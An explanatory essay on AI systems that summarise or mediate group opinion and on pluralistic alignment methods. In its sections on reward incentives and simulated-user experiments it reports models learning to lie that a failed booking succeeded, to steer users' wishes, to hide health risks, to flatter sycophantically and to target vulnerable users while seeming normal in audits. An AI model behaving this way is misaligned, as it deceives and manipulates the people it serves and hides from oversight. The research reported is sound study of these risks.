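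## AI that summarises or mediates for a group

Anyone can check whose opinions a summary of a public consultation left out by comparing it with the comments people sent in. This check is impossible with a finished chatbot because its training mixed annotators' judgments with a vast amount of other text. Some systems also draft a statement for a divided group to agree on. People may change their minds after reading the draft, so these systems can reduce disagreement either by leaving views out or by changing what people think.

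### What summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion. The researchers collected written opinions from Americans on ten questions, with 300 people per question, and had the models summarise them. Another 4,500 people rated summaries, and the researchers used those ratings to train a small judge model. Given one person's opinion and a summary, the judge model scores from 0 to 1 how well the summary captures that opinion.

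To study minority opinions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked about tariffs and had two opposing sides, while the other asked how AI had changed people's lives. Each participant said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. All 18 models were worse at representing people who said it did than at representing everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07.

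A second definition of a minority was based on how unusual people's opinions were, regardless of how they saw themselves. Software converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked out the most unusual ones. For most models, these opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size showed a difference of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the gaps.

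The two definitions mostly pick out different people, since fewer than 10% of those who met at least one definition met both. On tariffs, the reported figures imply that about 18 people in 1,000 met both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One person who felt in the minority had written only that they weren't sure what tariffs would do, which many others had also said. Another person gave the unusual opinion that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority.

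Neither group consists of dissenting sources, because the software looked for unusual opinions among supporters of tariffs and among opponents separately. It would pass over an ordinary opponent even if opponents were few. A more direct test would compare how well a summary represents the smaller side and the larger one, but a lower score for the smaller side wouldn't prove suppression. Even if a summary gave a view held by 10% of people its full share, a tenth of the space, those people might well find the summary less representative than the majority did.

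The judge is also imperfect. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tried as a judge. It may also give low scores to hesitant or eccentric opinions whatever the summary contains, and the random groups don't rule out this bias. The gaps are consistent across models, but they are small enough for such a bias to matter.

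### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that people with opposing views can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. They discussed questions about British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in groups of up to five. The procedure was as follows:

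1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves, then write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the participants rank those too.
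6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

This reward model predicts a separate ranking for each person, whereas an ordinary one gives each answer a single score for everybody. The system then combines the rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method. If one draft would win a majority vote against each of the others, this method always picks it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, they also found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. The AI's and human mediators' statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position.

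The researchers also measured how close each statement's meaning was to the majority's and minority's opinions. The first statements gave minority views about as much weight as their share of the group, and the revised ones gave them more weight. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports a possible explanation. A first statement that represents everyone equally mostly reflects the majority, so the minority has the most to criticise, and the revision responds to that criticism.

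The statement's text gave dissenters no grounds for complaint, but participants' own opinions also moved closer together, which Data Phoenix describes as convergence towards the majority view. A minority could therefore gain space in the statement while its position lost support in the group.

Equal persuasion on both sides wouldn't have this effect. Suppose four people want to lower the voting age and one doesn't. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, the larger camp would lose more members than it gained. For it to grow, the lone objector must be more than four times as likely to switch as each of the others. Perhaps the majority tended to have better arguments, or people found it uncomfortable to stand alone. Discussion alone doesn't explain the convergence, because discussions without a mediator didn't reduce disagreement, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public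 Health.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The original analysis also found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs. Both findings are reassuring, though someone misled by a one-sided statement might not have felt any pressure.

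### Consensus as a goal

Critics question whether a mediator should aim for agreement at all. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as a necessary outcome, because its procedure always ends with a group statement and never with a finding that two positions are irreconcilable. He thinks the designers misread Habermas, who holds that people must be open to agreement to reason together but needn't reach it, and who calls consensus "unattainable".

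Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants never argue with one another. They write and rank in private, so dissenters can't press opponents for their reasons or rebut bad ones. The designers had also removed questions they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. That is a reasonable precaution in an experiment, but it excludes some disputes from the start.

Other critics worry about control. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes a common theme in their work, that people's approval of a statement isn't enough if they can't trace how their contributions shaped it or challenge how it represents them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) makes the related point that high rankings don't show whether participants worked through their differences or the machine's wording was vague enough for everyone to accept.

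In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues defend a looser idea of common ground. They mean claims that people accept for a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for the next discussion. They also write that the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend or reject, and that an AI mediator should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

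This reply works better as a defence of consensus in general than as a defence of this machine. The machine can report a disagreement, but it chooses the drafts it expects people to rank highest, and people may rank a frank account of a dispute below a pleasant generality. The essay concedes that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. It also says that the machine had no special mechanism for generating varied drafts, and that it might predict rankings less accurately for people who struggle to express themselves or don't write in standard English. Those people could lose influence even though the voting rule counts everyone equally.

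Scaling the method to larger groups could also erase minority views. The essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then merging the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally merging the clusters. Suppose 30% of residents hold a minority view and sit at random. They would be the majority at only about five tables, and about ten more would be evenly split. If each table and cluster passed on only its majority's position, the minority view would appear in around 10% of the tables' statements, even if it won half the ties, and would almost certainly win none of the ten clusters. The method would have to preserve minority views in proportion at every stage to avoid this. The experiments used small groups, so they didn't test whether it can.

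### Deliberation among language models

Some developers have language models discuss a question with one another, to get a better answer or to simulate a public debate. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, studied what happens to evidence in such discussions. They broke 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual claims. Each model received some of the claims about a case and an initial answer of "yes" or "no" to a question about it. The models then exchanged messages for three rounds.

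The researchers paid special attention to critical facts, meaning those that could change someone's judgment of the case if left out. By the last round, 22% to 72% of these facts no longer appeared in any model's message, depending on the model and on who could read whose messages. The models' positions also grew more alike.

Part of this loss is ordinary summarising, since a fact that nobody repeats in the last round may still be in the transcript. But discussion made the loss much worse. Copies of GPT-4.1 that wrote three rounds of messages about the news stories dropped 19% of the critical facts when they couldn't see one another's messages, and 68% when they could all read everything.

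In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority chose the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The answers assigned at the start therefore didn't fully determine the outcome, and the model's own leaning seems to have pulled the group back. When the researchers told the models to be stubborn, their positions stayed more varied, but the groups retained hardly any more facts. Preserving disagreement apparently doesn't ensure that a system keeps the evidence dissenters bring.

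Flechtner compared groups of models with human citizens' assemblies. The study draws on 1,980 runs with five models each, covering 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. In a third of the runs, the models only answered a survey twice, and in the others they held a discussion in between. The measure of diversity was the average distance between the members' survey answers:

| | Before discussion | Change after discussion |
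|---|---|---|
| Human assemblies | 18.8 | −1.2 |
| Groups of models | about 6.5 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The models began with about a third of the human diversity. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions and no randomness in their answers. Groups that mixed models from different companies still reached only about 9.5, or half the human figure.

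Flechtner then gave the models personas based on real participants' survey answers. Their starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, so models can express a wide range of views when asked to. However, they responded to discussion differently from people. In human assemblies, members' policy preferences moved closer together, more so than their views of the underlying considerations. The models with personas came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy preferences stayed as far apart as before. This test included only 60 discussions on three topics.

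The models' starting positions may explain why they converged in one study and drifted slightly apart in the other. Wan and colleagues assigned their models opposing answers, while most of Flechtner's began with similar views and had little room to converge. Both results suggest that simulated citizens are a poor substitute for real ones. If a city consulted five copies of a model instead of five residents, that choice would remove most of the dissent before the discussion began.

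### Why changing people can pay

A mediator rewarded for agreement can raise its score by writing a better statement or by changing what people will accept. Suppose it works with ten people on a series of related questions and scores one point each time somebody endorses a statement. Seven share a view and three dissent. The mediator can write statements that the seven endorse and score 7 every round. Or it can use the first round to win over the three, scoring only 4 because the majority dislikes that statement, and then score 10 in each later round.

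| Rounds | Total from writing for the majority | Total from changing the dissenters first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 10 | 70 | 94 |

Changing the dissenters gives the mediator a higher score from the third round onwards. Influencing people is one more way to raise the score, so the mediator can have this incentive without disliking dissent or even having a concept of it. A compromise that all ten people would endorse without being changed would score 10 from the start and remove the incentive. Three people are usually easier to change than seven, but if the three were immovable, the mediator might score higher by trying to change the majority instead.

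Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this idea a general form. Standard models of an AI system's decisions assume that one fixed function says how good each action is. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on a person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. A system that tries to please people at every moment then maximises

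R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ)

where aₜ is the system's action at step t, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step. (The full version also includes the state of the world.) Since earlier actions affect later values of θ, the system can raise the total by steering people into states of mind that are easier to please.

They prove that this happens under weak conditions in the simplest case, where a person has two states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. Changing the person is optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead if the system's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than the best it could earn without it. In the example with ten people, the average is 10 with the change and 7 without it.

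Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives of this kind but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead won't run a slow campaign of persuasion. It may, however, use clickbait, which pleases people immediately but loses their trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find a flaw in each. Five of them differ in whose judgment counts:

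| Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objection the person had at the start |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The one the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people think better than they would have alone |
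| Every one the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Often permits the system only to do nothing |

They liken RLHF to judging by the person's view at the end, since annotators evaluate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The Habermas Machine has a weaker incentive to influence people. It selects drafts by predicting rankings from opinions people have already written, so changing their minds later would not improve a draft's predicted ranking. But its designers trained it on rankings people gave after reading the statements, so the training would have favoured statements that won readers over on the spot.

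This incentive comes from maximising a score over time and is unrelated to logical consistency. A mediator that handled a single yes-or-no question over many rounds would have it too.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives produce manipulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

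In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This second tactic is a small but clear case of trying to change what a person wants because their original wish is hard to satisfy.

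In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues designed the task so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the conversation more highly, a set-up they acknowledge was unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

When users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, the model learned to agree with them strongly, however extreme they were, instead of trying to change them. Flattery was the easiest way to please one user at a time, and it puts no pressure on dissenters to conform. A mediator can't flatter each member of a group as easily, because they all read the same statement.

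A model can learn to manipulate users even when few of them are vulnerable. In conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users easy to exploit, and the background information described these users as gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treated the rest normally. An audit of average behaviour could miss this. Extra safety training and filters helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

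These results show that training can produce manipulation when feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback does. The users were simulated, the model was small, and newer models may behave differently. But companies do train on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with three rewards, one based on "Love" reactions from people chatting with Meta AI and the others on helpfulness and safety. The researchers noticed that the "Love" reward sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with "Love". This distortion is much milder than manipulation, but both result from training on user feedback.

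### Persuasion and manipulation

People can change their minds, or lose a vote, without being suppressed. Someone who opposes lowering the voting age to 16 may read how the policy worked elsewhere and decide that it is a good idea. That person has not been treated unfairly. They would have reason to complain if they gave way because the statement hid the strongest objection, or because it began with "We believe" and they assumed everyone else agreed.

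Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, call a chatbot's change of position during a conversation principled if it responds to new evidence, a new argument or a value that hadn't come up before, and capitulation if it responds only to the user's insistence or displeasure. In a small test on disputed moral questions, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view without giving good reasons. The same distinction can apply to people whose views a mediator has changed, though somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason.

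Carroll and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe a system that turns a user into a conspiracy theorist and a system whose influence seems desirable. In both cases the person objects to the influence beforehand and approves of it afterwards, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether the influence is desirable.

The convergence in the Habermas Machine experiments could be legitimate persuasion, conformity or a mixture of the two, and comparing opinions before and after doesn't show which. Researchers could learn more by asking former dissenters what persuaded them, showing them any arguments the statement had left out, and checking some weeks later whether they still held the new view.

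A mediator can also improve a discussion without bringing people's positions closer together. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) ran a randomised trial of an assistant that suggested messages to one person in a heated political conversation. That person could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views in public, but neither side's policy positions changed.

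## Methods that keep disagreement in the output

A chatbot can also show users a disagreement instead of settling it. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society accepts.) A steerable model takes whichever perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

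In the doctor example, 30% answered "sometimes". An Overton model would include that answer in every reply, a steerable model would give it to anyone who asked for it, and a distributional model would give it in three out of ten replies.

### Presenting, steering and matching

A model that presents both answers shows the view of the 30% in every conversation, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity, the share of the views it presents that people actually hold. If a model presented "never", "sometimes" and a third answer that nobody believes, its coverage would be 100% and its validity 67%.

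Recent benchmarks measure how well a model's answers cover the range of human opinions. PluralEval, described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), groups the opinions found in real online discussions and checks which groups a model's answer expresses. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models with better coverage on another benchmark, OvertonBench, tended to be less politically neutral. A cautious, centrist answer can therefore leave out the views on either side of it. Training can improve coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that fairly small models trained to give several perspectives covered more human viewpoints than a system that combined the outputs of several community-specific models.

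An audit of political positions, *POW* (2025), found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing but socially liberal. They would argue for views further to the left and more liberal than their own defaults. Llama 4 would argue for a wider range of positions than Llama 2, and models released since the audit may differ.

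This kind of refusal also limits steering. Even when steering works, the 30% have to know they can ask for another perspective, and anyone who doesn't ask gets the default. The model may also caricature the perspective it adopts. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing its answers with what the group actually says, and including questions on which groups hardly differ, to catch a model that invents differences.

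Correct answers may not show that a model has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could follow an organisation's own way of making decisions. In one domain, models that followed it to very different degrees made similarly accurate decisions. Personalised systems infer each person's preferences from past choices, so users don't have to ask. But Halpern and colleagues warn that these systems may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

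Matching the population gives the 30% exactly their share of the replies, but someone who asks only once hears one side, chosen at random. A good overall match can also hide large errors. Suppose half the population is over 50. If 50% of the older half and 10% of the younger half say "sometimes", the overall figure is 30%, and a model that reversed the two groups' opinions would still match it. Small errors can matter too. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 over three answers. A model that predicts 70/30/0 misplaces only a tenth of the probability but leaves out the smallest group's view.

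Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views counted. Only four of these dealt with presenting several answers, and none checked coverage separately for particular countries or social groups. A model could score well on such tests and still omit views that are common only within a minority.

### Training rules

Developers can also change the rule that turns people's picks into a policy. With ideal training and only two possible answers, the rules give the 30% very different shares of the replies:

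| Training rule | Replies that say "sometimes" |
|---|---|
| One reward model, strong optimisation (β = 10) | 0.02% |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 30% |
| A reward model for each camp, used in proportion to its size | 30% |
| Maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off camp | 50% |

The first row assumes a starting model that favours neither answer, and the second assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last row assumes that each camp cares only about how often the model gives that camp's answer.

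Developers can sort annotators by demographic group or by the pattern of their picks, then train a separate reward model and policy for each group. Strong optimisation no longer wipes out the 30%'s preference, because each policy amplifies only its own group's preference. The developer must still decide how to use the policies. If each policy supplied an equal number of replies, and the developer had split the 30% into two groups, "sometimes" would appear in two-thirds of the replies even though still only 30% of annotators preferred it. Wu and Bodhwani add that no choice of weights can restore a group that has no model of its own.

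In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a method that doesn't require knowing which group each annotator belongs to. It trains a set of reward models so that, for any two answers, the share of models preferring one matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer "never" to "sometimes", so should seven out of ten models. In their tests, such sets matched people's disagreements better than a single reward model did. However, the method matches the shares for each pair of answers separately, so a given reward model may hold a combination of opinions that no actual annotator holds.

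Maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off camp gives a minority more than its share. If 70% of the model's replies were "never", the other camp would be satisfied only 30% of the time. Splitting the replies evenly makes the lower satisfaction rate as high as possible, so even a camp of 1% would get half the replies. But if each camp valued the compromise "only in rare cases" 60% as much as its own answer, the rule would give the compromise every time, and the disagreement would disappear from the output.

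This rule needs better data than developers usually collect. When each person judges only one pair, a 70/30 split could mean two firm camps or a group of people who are each undecided. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, because members of firm camps would always repeat their answer, while people who each leaned 70/30 would repeat theirs only 58% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person provide enough information for any rule of this kind. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because changing how it balances people's interests normally means retraining the model. Shapira and colleagues reduce the computation by breaking the problem into steps that each use an ordinary weighted average.

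### Proportional rules

The simplest proportional rule, which voting theorists call random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random for each reply and gives that person's favourite answer. It requires knowing each annotator's first choice, which pooled comparisons don't reveal.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, approximate it from comparisons alone:

1. For each answer, find the rival against which it does worst.
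2. Record the share of people who prefer the answer to that rival. No larger share can rank the answer first.
3. Give the answers in proportion to these upper limits.

With two answers, the limits are 70% and 30%, so the result is exact. It is also exact in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, where the limits of 60%, 40% and zero match the shares of annotators who rank each answer first. With many answers, the limits can be much too high. Kim and colleagues prove that with 20 answers, no rule based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every camp more than a tenth of its share.

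They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, treating everyone with the same favourite film as one camp:

| | How often people prefer its choice to a random film | Lowest fraction of its share that any camp receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 49% |

The proportional rule protects small camps by recommending films that most other people like less. The trade-off was smaller when Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on ordinary requests with simulated groups that preferred different writing styles. Its answers beat the original model's 84.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% after direct preference optimisation, and the worst-treated group got 50% of its share instead of 38%. When the groups differed in expertise, that figure rose only from 13% to 14%. Another model, GPT-4.1, supplied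 the preferences and sorted the replies, and its errors may have made the results less clear.

No rule can be proportional and always choose an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the doctor's case, "Never" is such an answer, so a rule that always chose the majority's preference would have to include it in every reply. Kim and colleagues offer developers a setting that adjusts the balance between the two goals, so developers must decide how much a majority should count.

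### Maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't give each answer a single score. It trains a policy against rival policies, and aims for one whose answers no rival's answers would beat on average. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this approximates a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery that gives each answer y with probability p(y) is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

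Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z) ≥ 0

where the sum covers every pair of answers.

When there are only two answers, a maximal lottery doesn't protect the minority, even though the rule can randomise. In the doctor's case, M("never", "sometimes") is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. If a lottery picks "sometimes" with probability s, always choosing "never" beats it by 0.4 × s, so the lottery can be maximal only if s is zero. The same reasoning applies to a 51/49 split.

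Maximal lotteries randomise only when no answer beats or ties with all the others, as in Condorcet's cycle. With three equal camps, each answer gets a third of the replies. With unequal camps, the shares needn't follow the camps' sizes, and a smaller camp's favourite can appear more often than a larger camp's. If the camps whose favourites are x, y and z make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the lottery gives x 50% of the time, y 20% and z 30%.

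Maura-Rivero and colleagues think an answer that most people like best should win every time. Nash learning meets this standard, so it would choose A in the example with A, B and C, where ordinary training favoured B. Halpern and colleagues give a different argument for the method. They compare the best possible total satisfaction with the total each method achieves. If people's picks closely track how much they value the answers, the worst-case ratio between the two totals is at most about half as large for Nash learning as for ordinary reward training. Neither argument is about giving a minority its share. In practice, developers also penalise drift from the starting model, so a few "sometimes" replies may survive if the starting model produced them.

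### Consistency across users

A model that gives 30% of its users a different answer is inconsistent across conversations. It may also be inconsistent within one conversation, depending on what it selects at random.

In the example of the 101 annotators and their three linked questions about a draft answer, a model that answers each question separately, in proportion to the votes, will often give contradictory replies to someone who asks all three. If the model picks one annotator at random at the start of the conversation and follows that person's views throughout, its replies are always consistent. Over many conversations, each annotator has equal influence. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this method, because they apply to procedures that return one set of judgments for the whole group. The model has to keep the same annotator for as long as the user relies on the answers.

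The remaining inconsistency is usually tolerable in separate conversations. Two people who each ask how honest to be with a dying parent can get different advice, and neither family has to act on the other's. The inconsistency becomes a problem when people are entitled to equal treatment. If an AI system decided benefit claims by drawing a different set of values each time, two claimants with identical circumstances could get opposite decisions, and the one who was refused could fairly object.

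Pluralistic methods can postpone the choice between answers in conversation, but not when a system takes a single action for everyone. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, where residents might split 50/30/20 between a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions and no change. A chatbot can describe all three views, argue for any of them or reproduce the split. A system that controls the traffic barriers has to open or close each street. Drawing a policy at random, in proportion to support, would give the smallest camp a 20% chance, but everyone would then live under whichever policy was drawn. The city could let the camps take turns over many unrelated decisions, but not over decisions that depend on one another, as the party's promises on taxes and spending did.

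### The case for a moral floor

Some disagreements may not be worth preserving. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that matched this population would endorse it in about three out of ten replies. Majorities can also hold harmful views. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable, so a model aligned with local opinion might help users with bribery.

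Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards for models that no amount of public support can override. A model should aim to be competent, meaning its help works in practice, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. By lawful they mean supporting predictable rules that apply equally to everyone, rather than obeying every statute. Beyond these standards, they want models to adapt to local customs and to present the range of reasonable views on genuine trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

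The doctor's case involves both sides of this distinction. A chatbot discussing medical ethics could present "never" and "sometimes" as reasonable views. A model that spoke to patients itself could choose its emphasis and timing but could not tell a comforting lie, even if most annotators wanted it to. The floor therefore removes the 30%'s influence over the model's own conduct. This is suppression in the sense of lost influence, so the floor's defenders have to show that the 30% were not owed influence on that point.

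One objection is that nobody elected the people who set the floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. They also argue that ordinary preference training has little democratic authority either, because it reflects whichever annotators a company happened to pay. That is a good criticism of current practice, but it wouldn't apply to a representative public process.

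Another objection is that the floor presents Western values as universal. Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice comes from a particular tradition, but they say that each standard can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, and honesty against the model's own internal estimates. This reply works better for some of their examples than for others. Evidence about harm to children bears directly on advice about physical punishment, and accuracy rules out calling same-sex attraction a disease. But no such check settles whether someone who simply disapproves of same-sex relationships is wrong. By their own criterion, that view seems to belong among the trade-offs above the floor, although they cite rejection of same-sex relationships as a reason for having one. Excluding it would require arguing openly for a moral standard, such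 as equal rights.

### Negotiated norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also reject adding up preferences and propose negotiation instead. Under their contractualist approach, an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and developers should be able to justify those norms to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

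The number of people on each side then matters less than their reasons. If most users would enjoy stories copied from living authors, the authors could still have a veto. When people disagree about whether something is harmful, developers might consult those it affects most, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. In the doctor's case, the two sides might agree that a medical assistant should ask patients in advance how much they want to know, so the 70/30 split wouldn't have to decide the matter.

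People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that little is lost when the effects on others are small, because each party can use its own system. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system can seriously harm outsiders, but expect people to agree more easily on minimum safety standards than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, which avoids the burden of real negotiations. This could weaken a dissenter's veto, because a developer could dismiss an actual objection by claiming that a reasonable person would have agreed.

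Kazeev and Phan worry instead that parties with harmful values could negotiate a harmful norm and make it look legitimate. Contractualists can answer that the victims of such a norm would have good reason to reject it. That answer depends on the victims taking part in the negotiation, or on someone representing them faithfully.

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B to negotiate by giving two copies of it opposing aims and having them discuss moral dilemmas for up to seven turns. In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy had to honour the client's confidentiality, and the other had to seek justice for the prisoner. A separate model judged whether they had agreed on a plan and scored the result. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average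 number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another judge model preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's in about 60% of comparisons where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues caution that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and they didn't measure how well the plans served each side's aims. Any negotiation that ended without agreement earned zero reward, even if a copy of the model had held out through the seventh turn because of a good objection. The training therefore gave each copy a direct incentive to stop dissenting.
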